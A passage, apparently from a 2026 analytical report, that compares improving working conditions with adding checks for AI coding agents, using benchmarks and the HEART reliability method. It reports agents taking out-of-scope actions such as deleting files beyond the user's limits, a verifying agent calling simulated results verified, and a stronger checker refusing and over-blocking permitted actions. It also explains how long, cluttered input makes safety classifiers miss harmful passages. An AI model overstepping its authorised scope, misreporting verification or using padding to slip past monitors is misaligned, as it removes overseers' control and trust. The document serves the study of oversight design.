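CoworkerBench also shows why running the same model again gives a weak second opinion. Astra 6.2 failed all three attempts on 16% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 3% expected if its failures were independent. Some tasks are hard for it every time, just as some errors are hard for every reviewer to catch. Even where a second attempt would succeed, someone still has to recognise which attempt was right, and on the first attempt the model may already have sent an email that nobody can retract.

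The kind of test also matters, because general capability predicts some behaviours better than others. Barres and colleagues found that a broad index of general capability correlated strongly with models' results on most of CoworkerBench's checks (0.87) but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30). On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technically difficult checks and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness, such as not promising a customer something that only a manager could approve. Making models reason for longer reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%.

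Agents probably fail less often at ordinary office work than those percentages suggest, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had already failed. The correlations also come from only eleven models. But most of the harm that approval prompts are meant to prevent comes from agents failing to hold back, and a company that picks a model by its general test scores is selecting mainly for something other than restraint.

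### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most coding agents fall outside that category.

Article 14 mainly requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, by their faces for example, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The children's hospital also wanted separate checks but mostly did not get them.

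Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

The Act is much more explicit about reviewers' competence than about their working conditions. Neither article limits how many decisions a person may have to make in an hour or sets a minimum time for each. "Necessary support" could include enough staff, and a regulator might argue that an exhausted reviewer cannot oversee effectively, but the text does not settle this. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general describe what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether they realistically can.

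As passed, the Act applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company can't rely on the original timetable alone to know when the duties apply to it.

### When a check causes more errors than it catches

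A check that depends on people also takes their time and attention. In the children's hospital, each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. If the ward has no extra staff, the checks leave nurses less time for other work, and each request for a second nurse may interrupt what that nurse was doing.

The formula for two reviewers shows when this cancels the benefit. Suppose a second check misses a share s of the errors that reach it, and the extra work raises the first reviewer's miss rate from m to m′. The check reduces uncaught errors only if

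m′ × s < m.

If the first reviewer misses 20% and a primed check misses 90% of what is left, the pair misses 18%. But the ward would be better off without the check if the extra work pushes the first reviewer's miss rate above about 22%, and a nurse would hardly notice a rise from 20% to 22%.

The benefit of a strong check is much harder to undo. A check that missed only 17% of the errors reaching it would still reduce uncaught errors in this example, even if the first reviewer stopped trying and missed every error.

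Adding weak checks can also make each of them weaker. A manager who responds to an error by requiring another signature adds to nurses' workload, which makes them more likely to skip the check or prime their colleague, raising both s and m′. Something similar would happen if Anthropic's first stage sent every flagged action to the user. Someone whose agent took 1,000 mostly harmless actions would get 84 needless requests, and might soon approve them out of habit.

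Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks only for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. A ward that double-checked one dose in ten would spend about 11 hours per 1,000 doses instead of 107. The second nurse would then have time to work out the dose alone, from the doctor's order, before seeing the first nurse's answer.

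## Overload and interruption of the AI model itself

The model makes every error that reviewers and classifiers have to catch. If better working conditions made the model more accurate, they would lower p, the share of its actions that are harmful, and leave reviewers and classifiers less to find. A model's working conditions, unlike a person's, consist almost entirely of text.

The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take into account at once. That limit covers the instructions, the conversation so far, any files or web pages the agent has opened, the results of its commands and whatever the model has written. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 1,000 tokens is about 750 English words. Some companies advertise windows of a million tokens or more.

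A model can be given too much text, too much irrelevant material, or too many instructions at once. Users can also interrupt it with new information or tell it to hurry. Several of these conditions usually occur together, since long inputs tend to be cluttered, so the most useful experiments change one condition and keep the others fixed.

### Long input

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding facts, answering questions about documents and understanding code. Each model got one score averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another averaged over lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 with its reasoning switched off.

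Truncation explains some of that loss. When an input was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle, so some models may never have received the text they needed. The loss also varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.2 remained nearly perfect at learning from examples, but its score for finding facts fell from 88 to 47. Many models lost less on code, which is encouraging for people who use coding agents.

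Accuracy also depends on where the evidence appears in the input. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised model that picks from a fixed set of answers were all least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle.

Longer documents also contain more distractions and may raise harder questions, so these results don't show that length itself does the harm. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems and added filler between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. In a separate test, they asked the models to copy out the facts and the question word for word, to confirm that the models could still find them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice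 problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. They then hid the filler from the model, which left only a large gap between the positions of the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's success at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97% to 47%.

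Length alone can therefore harm a model that has all the facts it needs. But Llama was a small model even then, and larger ones coped better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost seven percentage points on school maths problems and nothing on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 did slightly better on the maths than it had without them. (A Claude model appears to have lost far more on one task, but its results for two other tasks are identical at every length, which suggests a copying mistake.)

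*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested newer models by padding a set of abstract puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles, and found hardly any effect. GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% with 99,000 tokens of input and 42.0% with 790,000. That difference could be due to chance, but a real loss of about five points is also possible. The shorter input was already three times as long as the ones that had lowered Llama's performance, so the test doesn't measure the effect of the first 99,000 tokens. The result suggests that strong models now tolerate long inputs well when they don't have to find anything in the padding.

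### Irrelevant material

Clutter seems to impair a model more than length does. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, models that decide whether a text is harmful. In one set of texts, harmless encyclopaedia articles surrounded a harmful passage. In another, copies of the harmful passage filled the same space.

| What filled the rest of the text | Harmful texts detected at about 250 words | Harmful texts detected at about 32,000 words |
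|---|---|---|
| Harmless articles | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection of harm fell by 18 percentage points when the text was merely long, and by 51 points when it was also mostly irrelevant. These figures only roughly separate the effect of length from that of irrelevance, because repeating the harmful content gives a classifier more chances to notice it, which may hide some of the effect of length. The classifiers judged safe texts about as well as before, so the added text mainly caused misses rather than false alarms.

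Chen and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the model's attention, the weights it gives to each earlier piece of text, which add up to one. As the harmless text grew, the harmful passage's share of attention fell to between a fifth and a third of its original level. Removing everything except the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered detection to 24%, so a shorter input helped only if it kept the harmful passage.

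Splitting long texts into chunks and checking each chunk separately raised the average performance of six classifiers by 22% without retraining. This is a fairly clear success for reducing load, although the models were small and their developers had trained them almost entirely on short texts.

Anthropic saw a similar effect in the more capable classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When engineers also gave it the agent's own messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the decision.

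Those two reasons differ because text that is easier to read reduces load, whereas protection from the agent's framing makes the check more independent. A test that added neutral text of the same length would have separated the two, but Anthropic doesn't report one. It also gives no figures for the comparison, and with only 52 actions in the test set, chance may have contributed to the result.

A version of the classifier that saw even less text, only the agent's actions, missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages made the transcript longer, but the classifier needed them to identify which actions the user had authorised.

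A long history of an agent's own interactions can cause the same difficulty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites web agents that succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks after a long series of other interactions. The information they needed was still in the context window.

Deleting the history can be worse, though. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine older models tasks such as tracking several account balances through as many as 32 operations. Some runs kept the whole conversation, and others kept only recent turns and a record of the current state. Success fell faster with the shortened history, probably because it left out earlier reasoning that the models were still using. Mittal warns companies that trimming the history to save money is likely to backfire. *Useful Memories* similarly reports that making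 models repeatedly condense their experience into notes did far more damage than adding hundreds of thousands of tokens of padding.

### Many instructions at once

Each rule a company gives an agent to make it safer also adds to the agent's load. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a study in which 20 models wrote business reports that had to include up to 500 given words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. In another study, when five models had 80 rules to follow, almost every answer from each model broke at least one. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), several teams have now replicated the finding that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows.

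Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write texts that met between one and 12 requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter, and used software to check the results. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven requirements it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models met all their requirements less than half the time when given three or fewer.

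Much of this decline occurs because each added requirement gives the model another chance to fail, even if it is no worse at any single one. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, it will meet seven at once only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Similarly, an agent that gets each step of a long task right 98% of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 55% of the time. Mittal found roughly this pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

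A truly overloaded model would also do worse on each separate requirement, and Vasileva found this too. Averaged over the models, the share of individual requirements met was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1),

where k is the number of requirements. It was therefore about 72% for a single requirement and 41% for each of eight. In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy per step also fell, from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last. That is weaker evidence of overload, because one early mistake can make every later step wrong.

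Some of the decline in Vasileva's experiment occurred because models that reason at length sometimes reached their output limit before finishing the answer. With a limit of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second. The requirements were also stranger than most office instructions. For example, some sentences had to state their own word count.

The experiment measures the effects of lighter loads and extra checks on the same scale. When GPT-5.5 reviewed and corrected its own answer, it could handle one more requirement before its success rate fell below half. Claude 4.7 Opus gained nothing from this. Three other models could handle one or two more requirements when they were given five attempts and a success was counted if any attempt met every requirement. Dropping one or two requirements would therefore help about as much as a self-review or four extra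 attempts.

Even that comparison overstates the benefit of extra attempts, because it ignores the work of picking out the right one. The extra attempts also brought only about two fifths of the benefit they would have brought if failures had been independent, because models tended to fail the same tasks again, as in CoworkerBench. However, a company can drop a requirement only if the task doesn't need it or if ordinary software can enforce it. For example, a program can easily count paragraphs but can't easily check whether a letter to a customer is tactful.

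Reminders may take less effort than either remedy. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, users gave models up to six formatting rules at different points in a conversation. Repeating all the rules at the end raised the share of rules the models followed by 22 percentage points, even though it lengthened the input.

### New information in the middle of a task

Pausing a model does it no harm. Software can stop the model, store the text it was working from and resume from the same text the next day. Unlike an interrupted nurse, the model can't forget its place during the pause, although someone may have changed the files it was working on. An interruption affects the model itself only if the interruption adds something to the text.

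*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, handle new information partway through. The researchers altered conditions in maths and programming problems, let each model reason for 10% to 90% of its usual length, and then inserted a correction. Models that took the correction into account could still reach the right answer, but performance fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

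When models were given a correction 30% of the way through their reasoning and then made an error, their reasoning contained doubts about the correction in about 80% of cases. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. One problem originally described a jury that scored bands from 0 to y, and the correction changed the minimum score to 1. The model kept returning to the original wording and comparing the two versions.

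Adding a short note after the correction, written as if the model had confirmed that the correction came from the user, solved the problem on the easier maths tests and reduced it on the harder ones. The programming results remained fragile, especially for the Qwen3 models. Some suspicion is still useful, because attackers also try to slip instructions into the material an agent reads, and a model that accepted every apparent correction would be easier to hijack.

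These results may not apply fully to commercial agents. Wu and colleagues relied on open models because their test inserts text into a model's unfinished reasoning, which commercial services generally don't allow. They imitated the test on GPT-5.4-Mini with its normal reasoning switched off and saw the same kinds of failure, but that setup is a poor guide to how the model normally behaves. They also tested only one interruption at a time, in problems that required no tools.

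A user who spots a mistake in a request could instead stop the model and start again with a corrected request. Continuing usually used fewer resources, but restarting removes the contradiction between the old request and the new one. Restarting is probably safer when the model has nearly finished, because late corrections did the most damage.

### Being told to hurry

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with a request to answer faster. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones. Most of the loss came from models that stopped reasoning almost immediately, which the researchers call panic. They count a case as panic when the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining allowance.

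OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B stopped early on 30.5% of attempts at competition maths problems when the request came 30% of the way through, and on 4.6% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B stopped early more often than the smaller version (52.8% compared with 30.7%), so choosing a more capable model may not help.

In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws would win a prize. After being asked to hurry, it used the right numbers but made a mistake in the final division and gave the probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115. A few more lines of checking might have caught the error.

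"Panic" describes what the models wrote, and the experiment offers no evidence that they felt anything. A request to answer faster is an instruction to do less work, and some models followed it too literally. Developers can leave that request out of the prompt, whereas hospitals can't eliminate emergencies.

Forcing a model to stop reasoning doesn't reliably save time. When Wu and colleagues did this early in a hard problem, some models kept reasoning inside their answers, which became up to ten times as long as usual.

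### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Reducing load and interruption would help less if agents overlook errors even in short, uncluttered tasks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it.

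In 41 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Long records can't explain all of this neglect. Of the 95 runs, 59 came from a group with a median length of nine steps. Individual steps can be long, but these agents had not been working for hours. About 38 of those 59 runs contained contrary evidence. Agents acted on such evidence in only seven runs in the whole study, so they left it unused in at least 31 of the 38.

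Wang and colleagues judged which controls could have seen and reached each error.

| Control | Failed runs it could have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, written at the start | 64 |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against its environment | 41 |
| Restoring the agent to its state just before the error | 35 |

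Independent judges did best, at 74%. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 37% of the runs, because in most of the others the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

Anthropic's Claude made all these assessments from written instructions, and the study reports no measure of how well they would match people's judgments. In runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. Some disagreement is to be expected, because finding where an error starts is a slightly different task from finding the decisive mistake.

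The 74% is also an upper estimate of what judges would achieve, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents with a judge. A judge may read the evidence and still miss the error, as most of the CoworkerBench graders often did without a list of requirements. A judge that caught half of the errors it could detect would have caught 35 of these 95, the same number as for restoring an earlier state.

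The study also doesn't measure false alarms, because it includes only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain observations that seem to contradict the agent, such as an out-of-date web page, and a judge that objected to all of them would raise too many false alarms. Claude knew that every run had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to recognise.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the false belief or faulty plan. Typically the agents tried a different action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and got stuck again.

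A judge model can also be overloaded. If it has to read the agent's entire record, it may give the important line as little attention as the safety classifiers gave harmful passages in long texts. It would probably do better with only the user's request, the agent's claim and the relevant evidence. Choosing that evidence is difficult, because whatever chooses it could overlook the same line that the agent did.

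### Starting again with a clean context

Unlike a nurse at the end of a long shift, a model doesn't carry fatigue from one session to the next. In ordinary use, one session affects the next only if the software passes some text on, so the thousandth session of the day can begin in the same state as the first, which no rota or rest break can achieve for a person.

Du and colleagues used this in a simple remedy. They had a model copy the relevant facts from a long input, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new, short prompt. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. Its accuracy with no filler was 70.6%, so the new prompt recovered most of the loss. GPT-4o, which had lost less, gained at most about four points on a different test. The method works only if the model copies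 the right facts.

A model's performance also declines for different reasons than a tired person's. Du and colleagues suspect that training biases models towards certain positions in the text, and the safety classifiers were trained mostly on short passages. Better training might remove both weaknesses without changing the model's working conditions.

The number of instructions a model can follow reliably seems to depend mainly on the kind of instruction and the measure of success. Vasileva's models became unreliable beyond five or six requirements, but Kutomanov found that the much older GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 simple word-replacement rules with 95% accuracy. Vasileva notes that the five-or-six limit resembles that of human short-term memory, which psychologists often put at about four to seven items, but doesn't claim a shared mechanism.

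Restarting an agent with a clean context doesn't undo what it has already done. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A restart would have ended the waiting, but the account would have kept the wrong name. If the new session had begun with the old agent's summary, it might also have kept waiting for Alex to answer. Beginning with the user's original request and a fresh look at the chat would have been safer.

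## Comparing the two remedies by calculation

Better working conditions and added checks both reduce uncaught errors, but few studies test them side by side. Human reliability analysis can be used to compare them on one scale. Safety engineers use it to estimate how likely a person is to get a particular task wrong in places such as nuclear power stations, where serious mistakes are too rare and too dangerous to study by counting them.

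One of the simplest methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1985. The analyst first picks the description that best fits the task from a list of nine, each with its own basic error probability. The analyst then identifies the error-producing conditions, which are circumstances that multiply this basic probability. Each condition contributes a factor of

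(E − 1) × A + 1,

where E is the condition's maximum multiplier and A is the share of its full effect that applies, from 0 to 1. An absent condition contributes a factor of 1, and a condition at full strength contributes E. Multiplying the basic probability by all the factors gives the estimated probability of error.

### The multipliers

*Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reprints the original HEART multipliers. Bell and Williams checked them against later research in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016). They assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They revised six multipliers, kept the rest and added two conditions.

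| Error-producing condition | Original maximum | 2016 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 11 |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Too easy a way to suppress or override information | 9 | 9 |
| Overload from too much information at once | 6 | 6 |
| Distraction or interruption | Not listed | 4 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 3 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | 3 |
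| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Boredom, or work with little meaning | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The stressors that interest designers of healing environments rank near the bottom. Even the factor of 2 for a poor environment is probably too high for an office, since one of the studies behind it compared people working at 10°C and at 25°C. Time of day, the other new condition, matters slightly more. Bell and Williams estimate that people are 2.4 times as likely to make an error at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon.

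The largest multipliers in the table concern the work itself. A stream of approval prompts that are nearly all harmless arguably has a low signal-to-noise ratio, and a "don't ask again" button makes warnings very easy to override. Williams did not have AI agents in mind, so these matches are loose, but they suggest that a company should examine what it shows reviewers before examining the room they work in.

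HEART also multiplies errors by up to 1.2 for each person beyond those the task needs, a small penalty that is relevant to second reviewers. The recent evidence for this is a single study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test with an extra person present.

### A hurried review

Suppose a developer reviews an agent's changes in a hurry while messages keep arriving. The closest description in the original table is a "fairly simple task performed rapidly or given scant attention", which has a basic error probability of 0.09 (likely range 0.06 to 0.13). For a reviewer, an error means missing a fault that is present.

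If distraction applies at half strength, its factor is (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 2.5. If time pressure applies at a fifth of full strength, its factor is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1, or 3. The probability of missing a fault is then 0.09 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.675.

The company can remove both stressors or add an independent check that misses 11% of the faults reaching it. Claude Code's classifier missed dangerous commands at about that rate in Anthropic's experiment.

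| Remedy | Probability that a fault gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 0.675 |
| Remove distraction and time pressure | 0.09 |
| Add the check | 0.074 |
| Do both | 0.0099 |

Adding a check does slightly better than improving the reviewer's working conditions, though the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Doing both lets through about one-ninth as many faults as better conditions alone. But whichever remedy is added second stops far fewer faults than it would have on its own. The check stops about 60 of every 100 faults if the reviewer is hurried and distracted, but only eight if the reviewer is not, because the reviewer then misses fewer.

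### The break-even rule

Let b be the basic error probability, F the product of the factors for the stressors the company could remove, and c the share of the reviewer's misses that the check also misses. Removing the stressors leaves an error probability of b. Adding the check leaves b × F × c. Removing the stressors is therefore better when

c > 1/F.

In the example F is 7.5, so the check has to miss less than about 13% of errors to do better than reducing load and interruption. The basic probability cancels out, which is convenient because it is hard to estimate. The threshold would still be about 13% if the review counted as a "routine, highly practised" task, with a basic probability of 0.02.

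F should include only the conditions a company can remove. If it can hold back the messages but can't move the deadline, F is 2.5, and any check that misses less than 40% does better than holding them back.

In HEART, the lack of an independent check multiplies errors by at most 3, so adding one should leave at least a third of them. A check that misses a third would reduce 0.675 to 0.225, which is much worse than removing both stressors, equal to removing the time pressure alone, and slightly better than removing the distraction alone. The check in the example does better only because it is much stronger than the typical check HEART assumes.

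A second rule follows from the fact that no probability can exceed 1. Even if bad conditions made the reviewer miss every fault, the check would let through only a share c of them, where c is the check's miss rate. So if c is lower than the reviewer's miss rate in good conditions, adding the check always beats improving the conditions. A company can apply this rule without estimating any multipliers, because it needs only the miss rates of the check and of a rested, undisturbed reviewer.

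### Dangerous commands

Rough estimates of both rates come from an experiment in which Anthropic replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a dangerous command. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts missed about 95% of these commands, testers early in a session missed about 83%, and the classifier missed 11%.

If session length caused the whole difference between the testers, replacing tired reviewers with fresh ones would divide misses by 95/83, or 1.14. The break-even miss rate is then 87%, and the classifier's miss rate is far below that. It is also far below the fresh testers' miss rate of 83%, so by the second rule, improving the testers' conditions could not have matched the classifier unless it also made the testers better than they were at the start.

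The rule should use the classifier's miss rate for the commands that people approved, but 11% is its miss rate for all the commands. Of the 1,053 commands, 110 got past both the testers and the classifier, compared with about 100 (910 × 116 / 1,053) if their misses had been independent. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 experiments, so some commands were probably hard for both to catch. The classifier missed 12% of the commands that testers approved and 4% of those they blocked. The right value of c is therefore 12%, which hardly changes the result.

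| Who reviews the commands | Dangerous commands missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Tired reviewer | 95 |
| Fresh reviewer | 83 |
| Tired reviewer and classifier | About 11 |
| Fresh reviewer and classifier | About 10 |

The last two rows assume that the 12% applies equally to fresh and tired reviewers, which Anthropic's published counts can't confirm. If it does, a company that already has the classifier catches about one more command in 100 by keeping its reviewers fresh.

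Stressors measured elsewhere have also had smaller effects than HEART's maximum multipliers allow. Interruptions in the Toronto experiment and dim light in the Army pharmacy each multiplied errors by only about 1.5. A check that caught half of the remaining errors would therefore have reduced errors more than ending the interruptions or installing the lamps.

Some checks are weaker than that. By the best estimate, mandatory double-checks in the children's hospital left at least 89% of errors in place. Ending the interruptions or improving the light would reduce errors by much more than a check of that kind.

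### A check that does not know the limits

A check's miss rate also depends on what it has to catch. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the commands in the tester study but 17% of the real overeager actions. After changes that followed tests by the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks. In the hurried review, adding a check that misses 17% would leave an error probability of 0.115, which is higher than improving the conditions would leave.

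The rate can be far higher when an action is wrong only because it crosses a limit the user never stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

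In these runs, the automated checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so these tasks gave little evidence that the checkers could distinguish between them.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only a certain person's files for a certain project in a certain environment. They showed the checkers the same recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence.

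| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both misses and false alarms, which changing the decision threshold can't do. In the hurried review, adding Claude Code's checker would help less than improving the conditions if the checker's miss rate were 67%, and more if it were 8%. This comparison is rough because the 67% comes from only 24 actions, and the checker's results varied when it judged them again. It missed 13 the first time, 16 in another test and 10 in a third.

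A stronger model did not fix the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. In the original runs, 91 of the 384 tasks ended with a change outside the permitted limits. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed such an action. Stating the limits lowers p, the share of actions that are harmful, which makes it different from both lightening the reviewer's load and adding a check.

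Users would find it harder to get the same result. Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the benchmark's answer key and so left nothing out, but users writing limits from memory will forget some, and writing them takes effort. The study also had no human reviewer. A developer who knows which files belong to a colleague might refuse a deletion that the checker, without that information, would allow, so the classifier's large lead over people on obviously dangerous commands may shrink or disappear for this kind of error.

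### How far to trust HEART

HEART's maximum multipliers are judgements based on data. Bell and Williams looked at how the results for each condition clustered and estimated the worst case. For emotional stress, they cite individual results ranging from 1.02 to 2.2, and they chose a multiplier of 2. They found even their multiplier of 4 for distraction a little surprising, because intuition suggests a much larger effect.

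The analyst then has to judge A, and according to Aghaei and colleagues, HEART gives little concrete help with this. The result is sensitive to A. If A in the hurried review were 30% instead of 50% for distraction, and 10% instead of 20% for time pressure, F would fall from 7.5 to 3.8. The check could then miss up to 26% of errors and still be the better remedy.

The example also counts haste twice, because the task description with a probability of 0.09 already includes speed. Leaving out the time-pressure factor reduces the estimate for the hurried review from 0.675 to 0.225. But removing the haste should then lower the basic probability too, and HEART has no close match for an ordinary review done at a comfortable pace. If we use 0.03, HEART's value for tasks that fit no description, better conditions would leave an error probability of 0.03 and the check would leave 0.025, and the threshold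 happens to be 13% again.

Multiplying the factors together is another assumption, and it can produce probabilities above 1. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design*, asked eight experienced nurses to rate the conditions for giving an intravenous drug in an imagined intensive care unit for newborns. Their ratings gave factors of 10 for lack of time, 3.7 for distraction, 2.7 for lack of independent checking and 6.6 for confusing labels. Multiplying these by a basic error probability of 0.002 gave an estimated chance of error of 1.33, which the researchers had to reduce to 1.

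The choice of task was just as uncertain. Some of the nurses at first preferred the description "complex task requiring a high level of understanding and skill", which has a probability of 0.16 in the original table, 80 times the value they ended up using.

Their ratings are still interesting as a ranking. They imply that having enough time would reduce errors about as much as removing distractions and adding an independent check combined. This supports reducing load, but the ratings are eight people's opinions about a written scenario, and the multipliers they started from already gave time pressure the most weight.

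Multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability avoids probabilities above 1. In the hurried review, odds of 9 to 91 would become 67.5 to 91, a probability of 0.43. The break-even miss rate would then be 21% instead of 13%, so a check that missed 17% of errors would become the better remedy instead of the worse one. Nothing in HEART shows which calculation is more accurate for a reviewer who is both hurried and distracted.

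Regulators have similar worries about the field as a whole. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, write that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data. They add that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. They tabulate data separately on how conditions combine and on how one error depends on another, the two things the simple calculation leaves out.

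HEART has done reasonably well in testing. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a validation study of HEART and two other methods by Kirwan and colleagues, in which the estimates correlated significantly with known error rates and had an average precision of 72%. In this field, a precise estimate usually means one within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good enough to distinguish a condition that multiplies errors by 11 from one that multiplies them by 1.4, but not to determine which remedy is better when the estimates are 0.09 and 0.074.

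HEART's basic probabilities may also be much too low for people who approve an agent's actions. Its worst category, a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, has a basic probability of 0.55. Even the fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse than that. If real reviewers are anywhere near as unreliable, improving their conditions can't achieve much by itself. Where a company has measured miss rates, it should use those and keep HEART for deciding which conditions to investigate first.

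### What each remedy costs

An automated check is fast and cheap to run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a model that approves or blocks commands after seeing a short report of what each one did in a sandbox. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and the computing cost was about two cents per task. By comparison, a second nurse's double-check in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes.

Gathering the evidence added very little to that cost. Without the reports, the same model took 3.3 seconds and cost only slightly less. In one case, a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote some of the project's source code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, but the report showed the damage.

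The cost of better conditions varies much more. If removing time pressure means that each reviewer handles half as many changes, the company needs twice as many reviewers. Holding back messages until a review is finished causes only some delay. In the hurried review, a company could hold back messages, keep the deadline and add the check. The error probability would be 0.09 × 3 × 0.11, or about 0.03, a third of the 0.09 it would get by removing both stressors without adding a check.

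False alarms can reverse the result by adding to the reviewer's work. Suppose the check sends its false alarms to the reviewer, and this raises time pressure from a fifth of full strength to three tenths. The factor for time pressure rises from 3 to 4, and the reviewer now misses 90% of faults. With the check, 9.9% of faults get through, slightly more than the 9% that would get through with better conditions and no check.

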